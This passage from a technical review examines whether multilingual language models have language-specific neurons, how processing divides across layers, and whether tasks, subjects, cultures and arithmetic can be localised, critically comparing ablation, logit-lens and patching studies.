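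### Specific compared with which languages?

In Llama 3.1 8B, the distribution-aware method classed 93 percent of the Chinese-related neurons as shared, mostly with Japanese, and only 27 as specific to Chinese. The shared proportions were 88 percent in SmolLM3 3B and 83 percent in Qwen3 4B.

Other researchers have found neurons that look purely Chinese. Armstrong and colleagues compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and found almost completely separate sets of neurons. In Mistral 7B, switching off the Chinese set severely damaged the model's Chinese but barely affected its English. In an example from *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ablating Chinese neurons raised the loss on a Chinese sentence by 10.7 nats per token and on an English one by only 0.5. Neither comparison included Japanese.

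The studies may disagree largely because they compared different sets of languages. This is an inference from the selection rules, since the studies also differ in their models and methods. Suppose a neuron is active on 60 percent of Chinese and Japanese tokens and on 2 percent of English and Spanish ones. In a comparison of Chinese, English and Spanish, its LAPE is 0.28, a low value that marks it as a Chinese neuron. Adding Japanese raises the score to 0.84, and the neuron now belongs to both Chinese and Japanese.

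The same reasoning applies to the distribution-aware method. Chinese and Japanese share 232 neurons. If Japanese were removed from the data, Chinese would be compared with only the other five languages, and its overlap with them would be no greater than before. With the same threshold, nearly all of the 232 neurons would then count as specific to Chinese. The number of purely Chinese neurons would rise from 27 to roughly 260, although the model had not changed.

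Indonesian may be a similar case. It looked like the most separate of the seven languages in Llama 3.1 8B, with 915 neurons of its own and only 84 shared, but the comparison did not include Malay, which Indonesian speakers can largely understand. Rahmanisa and colleagues found a strong overlap between the two when they applied LAPE to a set of languages that included both, in a model for Southeast Asian languages. Likewise, Gurgurov and colleagues found that 76.5 percent of the Dutch neurons in Llama 3.1 were also Afrikaans neurons.

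Ablation tests can miss such sharing too. Zeroing LAPE's Chinese neurons in Llama 3.1 8B also harmed the model's Japanese, which a test on only Chinese and English would not have shown. A claim that neurons are specific to one language is therefore most convincing when the test includes that language's closest relatives and the languages that share its script.

Languages can share neurons for reasons other than being related. Rahmanisa and colleagues found overlaps among Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which have little in common except that they are rare in training data. In Qwen3 4B, which was trained heavily on Chinese, the most common overlap involving English was with Chinese. In Llama 3.1 and SmolLM3, English most often shared neurons with French and Spanish.

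### Sharing also changes with the task

The methods so far give each neuron one label for all the text in a language. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) labelled neurons separately for each input. They gave the model the same sentence in ten languages and recorded which neurons had a positive activation on the last token, where the model begins its answer. They called a neuron all-shared if it was active in all ten languages, partially shared if in several, specific if in one, and non-activated if in none.

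The proportions depended on the task. The main model was BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions. All-shared neurons were much more common when it judged whether one sentence followed from another, or answered a question using a fact supplied in the prompt, than when it recalled a country's capital. For recalling capitals, more neurons were partially shared. Sharing did not always follow language families. In the sentence-judging task, German shared more neurons with Russian than with French.

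Wang and colleagues also found that almost no neuron kept the same label throughout a test set. They conclude that the meaning of the input determines a neuron's behaviour, but their criterion is very strict. The test on capitals had 348 items, and a single exception disqualified a neuron. A neuron with a 99 percent chance of behaving as Chinese-specific on each item, independently, would have only a 3 percent chance of passing. The finding rules out neurons with a perfectly fixed role, but it is compatible with neurons that respond to Chinese most of the time, which are the ones LAPE is designed to find.

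They then set each type of neuron to zero in BLOOMZ 7B and repeated the sentence-judging task:

| Neurons set to zero | Share of neurons | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8 | 41.8 | 51.1 |
| All-shared | 9.9% | 16.7 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| Partially shared | 10.3% | 52.9 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Specific | 3.1% | 53.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| Random | 15% | 53.1 | 41.8 | 50.4 |

Removing the all-shared neurons had by far the largest effect, while removing a random set 1.5 times as large did almost no harm. German accuracy was 3.5 percent, far below the 33 percent or so expected from guessing among the task's three possible answers, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers. These neurons may support coherent output in general, as well as whatever the languages share. The result was similar in LLaMA-2 7B Chat, where removing the all-shared neurons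 cut English accuracy from 59.1 to 3.0 percent and removing the specific neurons made no difference.

This does not refute the work on language-specific neurons, because "specific" means something different here. A neuron that is positive on one French token and negative on its nine translations counts as specific to French, even if it usually responds to something else. Tang and colleagues instead required a pattern over 100 million tokens per language. The answer in Wang and colleagues' task is also a one-word judgement, which requires little ability to write the language.

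### Where the methods agree

The methods choose rather different neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE and the distribution-aware method had only 989 single-language neurons in common, about a third of the latter's list. Those neurons were also the most selective. Replacing their activations raised the loss by an average of 0.265 nats in the intended language and 0.001 in the others. For the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE chose, the increases were 0.103 and 0.021 nats. The most reliable language-specific neurons are therefore those that both methods choose, about 0.2 percent of the model's neurons.

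Researchers also broadly agree that languages share most of what the model uses, though the amount of sharing varies. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) supports this with a different kind of experiment, which measured how well a model's internal states predict human brain activity. Removing the parameters that mattered for English, Chinese and French alike made these predictions worse in all three languages. Removing the parameters that mattered mainly for one language had consistently smaller effects, and the English and French parameters overlapped more with each other than with the Chinese ones.

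## How is the work on different languages divided among the layers?

A common account of multilingual models divides their layers into three stages. The early layers turn text in any language into content shared across languages, the middle layers work on that content, and the late layers turn the result into words in the output language. If this is right, language-specific neurons should be common at both ends of a model and rare in the middle.

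LLaMA-2 70B fits this description. Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 of its 23,000 language-specific neurons in the second of its 80 layers, about a quarter of all neurons in that layer. Layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, fewer than 1 in 250 of the neurons in each layer. The counts then rose gradually to more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers. The routers of mixture-of-experts models show a similar pattern.

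Not every model has the early peak. Gurgurov and colleagues found language-specific neurons mostly in the later layers of newer models, and they note that BLOOM already had the same pattern. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports a steep rise in the upper layers of the base version of Mistral Nemo. Adding up the paper's counts for seven languages gives 76 neurons in layer 26, 236 in layer 31 and 975 in layer 36. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, cannot explain the pattern in BLOOM or the base version of Mistral Nemo, because neither had it. A more even mix of training languages may be a better explanation, though the models differ in many other ways too.

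### Switching off neurons stage by stage

In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the three stages by ablation in two 32-layer chat models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct. When they converted the hidden states for non-English questions into words, they got mostly non-English words in the first layers, English words in the middle and non-English words again at the end. They therefore proposed that the models translate a question into English, solve it in English and translate the answer back. They also proposed that in the middle stage attention does the reasoning and the feed-forward layers supply the facts.

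Their method for finding neurons measures how much a layer's output changes when one neuron is missing:

importance = ‖layer output without the neuron − layer output‖

Removing a feed-forward neuron removes the term aᵢvᵢ, so its importance on a single token is the size of its activation aᵢ times the length of its output vector vᵢ. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 4 scores 2. Zhao and colleagues call a neuron specific to a language if its importance exceeds a threshold on every document in a corpus of that language. They also score rows and columns of the attention weights, which this report's definition of a neuron excludes.

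The rule does not compare languages, so a neuron that matters for every text in every language would count as specific to all of them.

Switching off the chosen neurons, about 0.13 percent of the total, almost eliminated the models' ability to summarise news in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The average score for overlap with a reference summary fell from 26.6 to 0.4 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.2 in Mistral, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. The chosen neurons are clearly necessary for this task, but the test did not include English, so it can't show whether they are specific to these languages.

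The tests by stage did include English. Zhao and colleagues treated the first 8 layers of Vicuna as the understanding stage and the last 2 as the generating stage. For Mistral, they used the first 6 and the last 3. The table gives percent accuracy on XQuAD, a reading comprehension test. "Other" is the average for German, Chinese and Spanish.

| Neurons switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other | Mistral, English | Mistral, other |
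|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Random, first layers | 57.8 | 53.9 | 58.1 | 55.5 |
| Language-specific, first layers | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Language-specific, middle layers | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Language-specific, last layers | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |

Switching off neurons in the first layers harmed the other languages and mostly spared English, as the three-stage account predicts. But the researchers had chosen the layer boundaries to produce this pattern on the Chinese part of the same test. In Vicuna, Chinese accuracy fell by 10.6 points with a boundary after layer 8, but by only 0.4 points with a boundary after layer 6. The researchers did not use German or Spanish to choose the boundaries, so those languages give a fairer test. German accuracy fell by 9.6 points in Vicuna and 6.2 in Mistral, and Spanish accuracy fell by 3.2 points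 in Vicuna and 6.6 in Mistral.

Switching off supposedly language-specific neurons in the middle layers also reduced performance in English, especially in Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on English in those layers. But the result would be the same if the middle layers processed language-independent content, since English questions would need those layers too.

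Comparisons with random neurons weaken part of the evidence on reasoning. On school mathematics problems, switching off the selected middle-layer neurons lowered Mistral's English accuracy from 46.0 to 38.2 percent, but switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it almost as much, to 39.2 percent. The difference was clear in Vicuna, where accuracy was 7.2 percent with the selected neurons off and 18.4 percent with random neurons off.

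The proposed split between attention and feed-forward layers is based on a test of common-sense knowledge. Switching off the middle-layer attention neurons cut Vicuna's English accuracy from 57.8 to 33.7 percent. Switching off the middle-layer feed-forward neurons barely affected English accuracy and lowered accuracy in the other languages by 2.0 points in Vicuna and 2.4 in Mistral. The claim that feed-forward layers supply multilingual knowledge therefore rests on a small effect.

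The ablation evidence is weakest for the generating stage. Switching off language-specific neurons in the last layers lowered summary scores in languages other than English by only 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral. Earlier layers may also help produce the output language, or the boundary where this stage begins may be set too late.

### Training only the chosen neurons

Zhao and colleagues also improved the base version of Mistral 7B by training only the neurons they had identified for one language, about 0.1 percent of the parameters, on Wikipedia articles in that language. With 400 articles per language, average scores for German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian rose by 3.4 points in mathematics, 4.4 in reading, 4.3 in common-sense knowledge and 2.3 in summarising. The gains were smaller with 800 articles, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to Wikipedia.

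They repeated the experiment with four languages in which the model was weaker. Each score is an average over the four tests, and the scores in the English row are also averaged over the four separately trained models.

| Language tested | No further training | Random neurons trained | Language-specific neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
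| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Training random neurons did not help, so the choice of neurons matters. But English gained 3.5 points without any English training text, more than any language the researchers trained. This looks more like evidence of sharing between languages than of the clean division of neurons by language that the researchers see in it. The training may have improved something that all the languages use, or simply made the base model better at answering test questions.

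### Reading the middle layers as words

Zhao and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to get words from the middle layers. A model normally turns only its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token, by comparing it with an output vector for each token. The hidden state has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so researchers can apply this final step early and see which token the model would predict without the remaining layers.

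In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to LLaMA-2, using prompts with one obvious next word. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower) for the model to translate. The correct answer, 花, and the English word "flower" are each a single token, so the researchers could track the probability of each from layer to layer.

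In the first 40 layers of the 70B model, neither word had a noticeable probability, and the predictions were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. In layers 41 to 70, the English word dominated, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word dominated only in the last ten layers. The same sequence appeared in the smaller versions of LLaMA-2 and in a task where the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence.

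Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) extended the method to whole sentences in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the earlier layers. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not. In general, nouns and verbs often passed through English, while grammatical words seldom did in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, a model trained on 23 languages. For Mandarin, 71 percent of words passed through English in Gemma 2 27B, which had the least multilingual training, compared with 41 percent in Aya.

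### English, or only closest to English?

Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers of LLaMA-2 represent concepts, and that these representations lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. On this view, a hidden state can produce an English word under the logit lens without containing anything specifically English, so they don't conclude that the model translates into English.

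An invented example with two coordinates shows how. The first coordinate stands for the concept of a flower, and the second for language, with positive values for Chinese and negative ones for English. The output vector for "flower" is (3, −1), and the one for 花 is (2, 2). A hidden state of (2, 0) contains the concept but no language. Its scores are 3×2 − 1×0 = 6 for "flower" and 2×2 + 2×0 = 4 for 花, so the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 88 percent and 花 12 percent. If a later layer adds 1 to the language coordinate, the scores become 5 for "flower" and 6 for 花. "Flower" scored higher at first only because its output vector has a larger concept coordinate, which could result from training mostly on English.

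The geometry of LLaMA-2's hidden states is consistent with this. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the hidden states align with the output vectors, on a scale where a typical output vector scores 100 percent. The score stayed near 20 percent up to layer 70 and then rose to about 30 percent. Most of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the logit lens, and those directions may carry the context and the intended output language.

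Schut and colleagues argue for a stronger role for English, partly because of an experiment in which they steered models towards topics such as animals. For each topic, they calculated a vector from the difference between texts about it and other texts, then added that vector to the hidden state. Vectors from English texts worked best, even for producing sentences in French or German. They reason that if the middle layers were neutral between languages, vectors from every language should work about equally well. However, the vectors for one topic were fairly similar across languages. English vectors might work better because the models represent English texts more accurately, which would give a better estimate of a shared direction. The experiment shows a bias towards English but does not show that the models first select an English word.

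A model trained without English provides a more direct test. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text. They trained another on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They analysed the models with cross-layer transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers. A transcoder breaks the layers' computation into features, few of which are active at once, and each feature can contribute to the output of several later layers.

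For each feature, the researchers calculated the entropy of its activity across languages, much as LAPE does for neurons. Features were fairly language-specific in the early layers, most widely shared in the middle ones and more specific again near the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with the most sharing in layers 5 and 6, so shared middle layers do not require English. More English in the training text can still make the shared content more like English. As the proportion of English grew, the overlap between its features and those of other languages rose from 77 to 84 percent. A 4-layer model did not show the three stages, so a model may need a certain depth to develop them.

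Harrasse and colleagues also provide causal evidence for the last stage, for which Zhao and colleagues had little. They switched off the late-layer features of one language and activated those of another, which made the right word in the new language much more probable. Making it the most probable word usually took further changes.

Tests of 2026 models suggest that the dominant language of the middle layers depends on the training data. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) examined Qwen3.5, a Chinese model family, as it summarised texts in other languages. In the 9B version, signs of most output languages emerged around layer 20 and became much stronger at layer 29. Chinese appeared much earlier, and the dominant internal language changed from English to Chinese in the middle layers. The abilities to translate and summarise emerged at about the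 same depth, which does not fit a strict sequence of solving a task first and translating afterwards.

The answer also depends on the measuring method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three probes to the same hidden states in up to 12 models. One was the ordinary logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction for each layer so that the hidden state better predicts the model's final output. The third finds the language whose typical hidden states are most similar to a given state, without decoding that state into words.

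The ordinary logit lens showed much more English than the other two probes. In Llama 3.1, for instance, English still had a large share under the logit lens in layers where the third probe already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens has the opposite bias, because it is trained to predict the final output and may therefore miss English used in the intermediate layers. Models with more multilingual training, such as Aya 23 and Apertus, showed less English under the logit lens too. Instruction tuning changed little. Bayazit and colleagues stress that nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so their comparison cannot show which probe is right.

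These results favour the view that languages share content, with a bias towards the main training language, over the stronger claim that models literally translate into English. All the results are compatible with the first view, while the claim of literal translation depends heavily on the logit lens.

### Following facts and grammar through the layers

Other experiments use activation patching, in which researchers move a hidden state from one prompt to another and observe the model's answer. This doesn't require them to identify which language the hidden state resembles. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) uses the technique to find out when a model determines which fact to retrieve and which language to answer in.

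Suppose one prompt is "France's capital is" and the other is "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is). The researchers took the hidden state of the last token in the English prompt and used it to replace the one at the same place in the Spanish prompt. When they did this in the middle layers, the models often named the capital in Spanish. The hidden state already contained the relation "capital of", but not yet the output language.

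A second pair of prompts asked for the capitals of different countries, "France's capital is" and "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is). When the state was moved at a somewhat later layer, the models answered "Berlin" in its English spelling. The moved state now determined the language as well, but the country still came from the Spanish prompt, so the models looked up the answer only after that layer.

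This order appeared in XGLM and EuroLLM, which generate text in the same way as the other models described so far. In mT5, which processes the whole input in a separate network before generating text, the relation and the language arrived at about the same depth. Fierro and colleagues note that an earlier patching experiment on translation found that the output language was determined first, so the order may also depend on the task.

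For XGLM and EuroLLM, the results suggest that languages share the representation of the country and the relation, and that information about the language enters shortly before the model retrieves the answer. If so, removing a fact from the shared part would probably remove it in several languages at once. The experiments used only facts that the models already knew, so they can't show how the models fail on facts they don't know.

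Grammar allows a similar comparison, because languages share some rules and differ on others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, first chose a task that works alike in English and Chinese. After "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In BLOOM 560M, largely the same attention heads were active in both languages, with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English. Two separate models, one trained on English and one on Chinese, also learned nearly the same procedure for the task, so a similar procedure alone does not prove that two languages share parameters. The evidence for sharing in BLOOM is the overlap in active heads.

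The second task required the past tense, which English marks on the verb and Chinese does not. In Qwen2 0.5B, both languages depended on heads that copied the verb from the preceding sentence. Switching off the last few feed-forward layers cut the model's accuracy in choosing the English past form over the present from 97 to 47 percent. The share of cases in which the right verb was the top prediction fell from 58.1 to 17.7 percent in English, but only from 25.1 to 24.2 percent in Chinese. The late layers were therefore necessary for a step that only English requires. They may still matter for Chinese in other tasks, since in this one the model only had to repeat a verb it had just seen.

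## Can tasks and subjects be located as well as languages can?

Languages are in one respect easier to locate than tasks and subjects. Chinese and English use different characters, so a neuron that responds to Chinese characters separates the two. Judging whether a review is favourable, adding two numbers and answering a biology question can all involve the same English words, so a neuron that responds to particular words may not separate them.

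### Neurons and weights for a single task

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, searched for task neurons in RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in missing words. They adapted the model to each of seven tasks by prompt tuning, which puts a few trainable vectors in front of the text and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. For each neuron, they took the average activation at one of these vectors as a cut-off. In a sentiment task, for example, they treated an activation above the cut-off as a prediction of "favourable" and one below it as a prediction of "unfavourable". A neuron's score was the share of correct predictions, or the share of wrong predictions if that was larger, since a neuron that is reliably wrong is just as informative.

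On one task, the best single neuron classified 91.6 percent of the texts correctly, compared with 91.8 percent for the whole tuned model. On another, the figures were 56 and 70 percent. These scores show only that the answer can be decoded from the neurons, so the researchers tested whether the model needs these neurons by adding random noise to activations. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell much faster when they added noise to the top-ranked neurons than to random ones. Neurons chosen for two other sentiment tasks also mattered more for the tweets than neurons chosen for unrelated tasks, so similar tasks share neurons much as related languages do.

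Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked instead at what changes when a model learns a task. Fine-tuning, or further training on one task, can alter every parameter a little. The researchers built hybrids of the model before and after fine-tuning:

hybrid = original + mask × (fine-tuned − original)

The mask is 1 for the chosen parameters and 0 for the rest. The hybrid model uses the fine-tuned value where the mask is 1 and the original value where it is 0. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the hybrid has 0.53 if that weight was chosen and 0.50 if it was not. The researchers then searched for the smallest mask that preserved the new skill. In RoBERTa, fewer than 8,500 parameters, about 0.01 percent, recovered over 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance. When they fine-tuned one model on several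 tasks at once, the parameter sets for different tasks barely overlapped, though the sets for similar tasks overlapped more.

However, those 8,500 parameters contain the last adjustment to an ability, which works only with the rest of the model in place. When the researchers set the other parameters to zero instead of their original values, even a mask covering 90 percent of the model preserved no skill. The result also depends on the training procedure. With AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, no small set of parameters recovered the skill until the researchers added a penalty on the total change in the parameters.

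### Subjects and languages under the same test

Armstrong and colleagues applied one method to languages and to academic subjects. They recorded each neuron's average activation, ignoring its sign, on text from four domains, and calculated how much of the total each domain accounted for:

share of domain d = average activation on d / sum of the averages on all four domains

A neuron that averages 0.9 on Chinese and 0.1 on each of three other domains has a Chinese share of 0.9 / 1.2, or 75 percent. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25 percent for each domain. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if its largest share exceeded 60 percent.

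One comparison used English, Spanish, Chinese and Python code. The other used four groups of subjects: mathematics and physics, biology and medicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For each domain, the comparison measured the damage from switching off the 2 percent of neurons with the highest share, then subtracted the damage from switching off a random set of the same size. Both sets excluded the most active 0.1 percent of neurons, because removing those harms performance on everything.

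| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selective for a subject group | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neurons selective for a language or code | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Average damage to the targeted language or code (nats) | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Average damage to the other three (nats) | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.01 |

None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models was selective for a subject group, and 99 percent of them had no share above 39 percent. Yet a probe could tell which group a question came from more than 85 percent of the time. For languages and code, the damage fell almost entirely on the target. The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral, where the loss rose by 8.58 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000, while the loss on English rose by 0.01. On average, switching off 2 percent of the neurons did 72 percent of the greatest damage that the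 researchers observed with masks of any size. (The paper's introduction gives 94 percent, which does not match its results.)

The 60 percent threshold is a poor measure of how many neurons a language needs. The four masks hardly overlap, so together they cover about 8 percent of the neurons, but at most 1.14 percent passed the threshold. Most of the neurons that the researchers switched off therefore had a preference too weak to pass the threshold.

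The result for subjects is also less clear-cut than the zero makes it look. Switching off a subject group's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 points more than the random control did on that group's own multiple-choice questions, and by 3 to 8 points on the other groups' questions. The average damage was therefore greatest on the target group, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the pattern as flat, and switching off the neurons for elementary science did harm every group. The researchers also measured languages by loss on running text but subjects by accuracy on exam questions. Measuring the loss on biology and history textbooks would allow a fairer comparison.

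Broad groups can also hide neurons that respond mainly to a narrow subject. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.1 on ordinary text and 1.0 on text about genetics, which makes up 5 percent of the biomedical material. Its average activation is 0.145 on biomedicine and 0.1 on each of the other three groups, so its biomedical share is 33 percent. The experiment therefore rules out neurons devoted to biomedicine as a whole more firmly than it rules out neurons devoted to genetics.

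### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues then tested whether the language and code neurons matter for mathematics. They used 150 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems in English. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
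| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Switching off the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons did. With 150 problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and the researchers drew only one random set per model, so small differences mean little, but this effect is too large and consistent to dismiss. The code neurons therefore look separate from English when the model is predicting English text, but not when it is solving problems written in English.

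In Llama, switching off the English or Chinese neurons also lowered the score by 10 points or more. The researchers suggest that a language's neurons contribute to mathematics if the model learned mathematics in that language. But they only presume how much Chinese mathematics each model was trained on, and the results do not obviously fit their explanation. Qwen was developed by a Chinese company, Alibaba, but switching off its Chinese neurons lowered its score by only 1.3 points.

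Their main explanation for the difference between languages and subjects is similar. Chinese, English and code consist of largely different tokens, so training on one mostly changes parameters that the others do not use. Biology and physics texts share most of their words and grammar, so training on them changes the same parameters. This is plausible, but Armstrong and colleagues studied finished models and did not train any to test it. Languages also differ from subjects in other ways. For example, a model has to produce different tokens to write Chinese than to write English, and the Spanish and Chinese neurons in these models were concentrated in the last layers.

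They also report that damage to the target grows with model size, from 1.82 nats at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.37 at 7 billion. The three models come from different companies and had different training data, so size may not be the cause.

### What related examples have in common

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that abilities have a location but single facts do not. They wrote each of 1,000 facts in five ways, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is", and used three published methods to locate the facts in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. If a fact had a fixed location, all five wordings should lead to it. The locations found for different wordings overlapped by only 37.3 percent for a method that selects neurons, 32.7 percent for one that selects layers and 7.2 percent for one that selects chains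 of connected parts.

To locate abilities, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answers across a whole dataset and kept the 0.08 to 0.28 percent of neurons with extreme scores. When they did this separately for two parts of GSM8K in LLaMA-2 7B, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96 percent.

The two tests are not equally hard, though. An average over hundreds of problems is much steadier than an estimate from one sentence, so two parts of a dataset could give nearly the same list even if the neurons had no special connection with mathematics. The GSM8K list shared 92 percent of its neurons with a list from another mathematics dataset, but also 40 percent with a list for classifying emotions and 15 percent with one for code.

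Ablation does not strengthen the case. The intact LLaMA-2 7B solved none of the GSM8K problems in this test, so switching off its mathematics neurons could not lower that score. Switching them off did lower accuracy at classifying emotions by 16 points and at judging film reviews by 37, but switching off the emotion neurons lowered the same scores by 14 and 36 points. The lists seem to contain neurons that help the model with many kinds of question, perhaps by getting it to answer in the expected form.

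Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned only the neurons they had located. After ten passes through the training data, LLaMA-2 7B solved 25.8 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 5.3 percent when they trained random neurons the same way. But when they removed the located neurons and trained all the others, the model reached 25.1 percent. Training the located neurons is therefore an efficient way to teach the model the task, but the model can also learn it without them.

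### Culture

The method that finds language-specific neurons can also be applied to cultures. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, collected proverbs, survey answers about values, rules of etiquette, poems and other material for six cultures, each paired with one language (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian). They applied the LAPE formula to cultures instead of languages, then removed from the results the neurons that LAPE had already linked to the matching language on Wikipedia text.

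In four models, an average of 56.7 percent of the culture neurons remained after this subtraction. Switching off the remaining neurons raised perplexity about 76 percent as much as switching off all the culture neurons. The effect on other cultures was small, and switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

The neurons are therefore necessary for predicting this material, but it is less certain that they represent culture. Danish proverbs differ from Danish Wikipedia in style, vocabulary and cultural content, so a neuron may be responding to informal Danish. The subtraction also removes only the neurons on LAPE's list, which has an arbitrary cut-off. Comparing cultures that share a language, such as those of Germany and Austria, would better separate culture from language.

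### A core region for all languages

In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for parameters that serve every language rather than just one. They trained LLaMA-2 further on text in six languages and estimated each parameter's importance by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss, which approximates how much the loss would change if the parameter were removed. They call the top 1 percent the core linguistic region.

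Setting the top 3 percent of parameters to zero in the 7B model raised perplexity on Arabic from 6.8 to about 127,000, while removing a random 3 percent raised it only to 7.9. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the damaged model did worse than uniform random guessing, which would give a perplexity of 32,000. Perplexity rose sharply in all 30 languages that the researchers tested.

These parameters are clearly necessary, but the evidence does not justify calling them "linguistic", because a model that cannot produce a sensible next token cannot do arithmetic or write code either. In the 13B version, resetting a single parameter in the first layer's rescaling step raised perplexity from 5.9 to about 83,000. That looks more like breaking a part that the whole network depends on than removing knowledge of language. Removing ten other important rows and columns from each weight matrix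 also destroyed the model's output, so the collapse did not depend only on a few such extreme cases.

A retraining experiment provides similar evidence. After zeroing the top 1 percent of parameters in the 7B model, Zhang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 Chinese texts and let the zeroed parameters change. Perplexity returned almost to normal in both Chinese and English, although the training included no English. Most of the model's English ability must have survived in the other parameters. When they held the zeroed parameters at zero, the model relearned Chinese after much more training, but its English stayed unusable.

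Their search for single-language regions gave more selective results. They took the most important 1 percent of parameters for each of the six languages and discarded any that also appeared in another language's list. Removing the Russian region raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 in Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 in Ukrainian, but by less than 10 percent in each of nine other languages. Removing the Arabic region cut accuracy from 25.6 to 1.5 percent on an Arabic exam and by 3 points on an English exam. Part of the Arabic drop came from a new tendency to choose option A, which was always wrong because the researchers had excluded the questions for which A was correct.

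*Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests that knowledge may be stored separately from language, because a model's language can improve without its knowledge improving. This observation does not identify any parameters that hold the knowledge.

### Arithmetic

Arithmetic is the task for which researchers have come closest to explaining what the located neurons do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers took the part of the hidden state that holds the sum in "6+8=" and copied it into a question about months, the model usually answered February.

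The model relies heavily on 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 to do addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86 percent. The model also uses some or all of these 28 neurons to answer questions about weekdays and times of day.

The 28 neurons form groups, each of which computes the remainder when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the remainder is 0 for 2, so the answer is even. It is 2 for both 5 and 10, and the remainder for 10 gives the last digit. The remainders for 20, 50 and 100 distinguish 22 from other numbers ending in 2, such as 12 and 32. Switching off just the two neurons for odd and even sums moved some of the probability to neighbouring numbers, such as 21 and 23 in this example.

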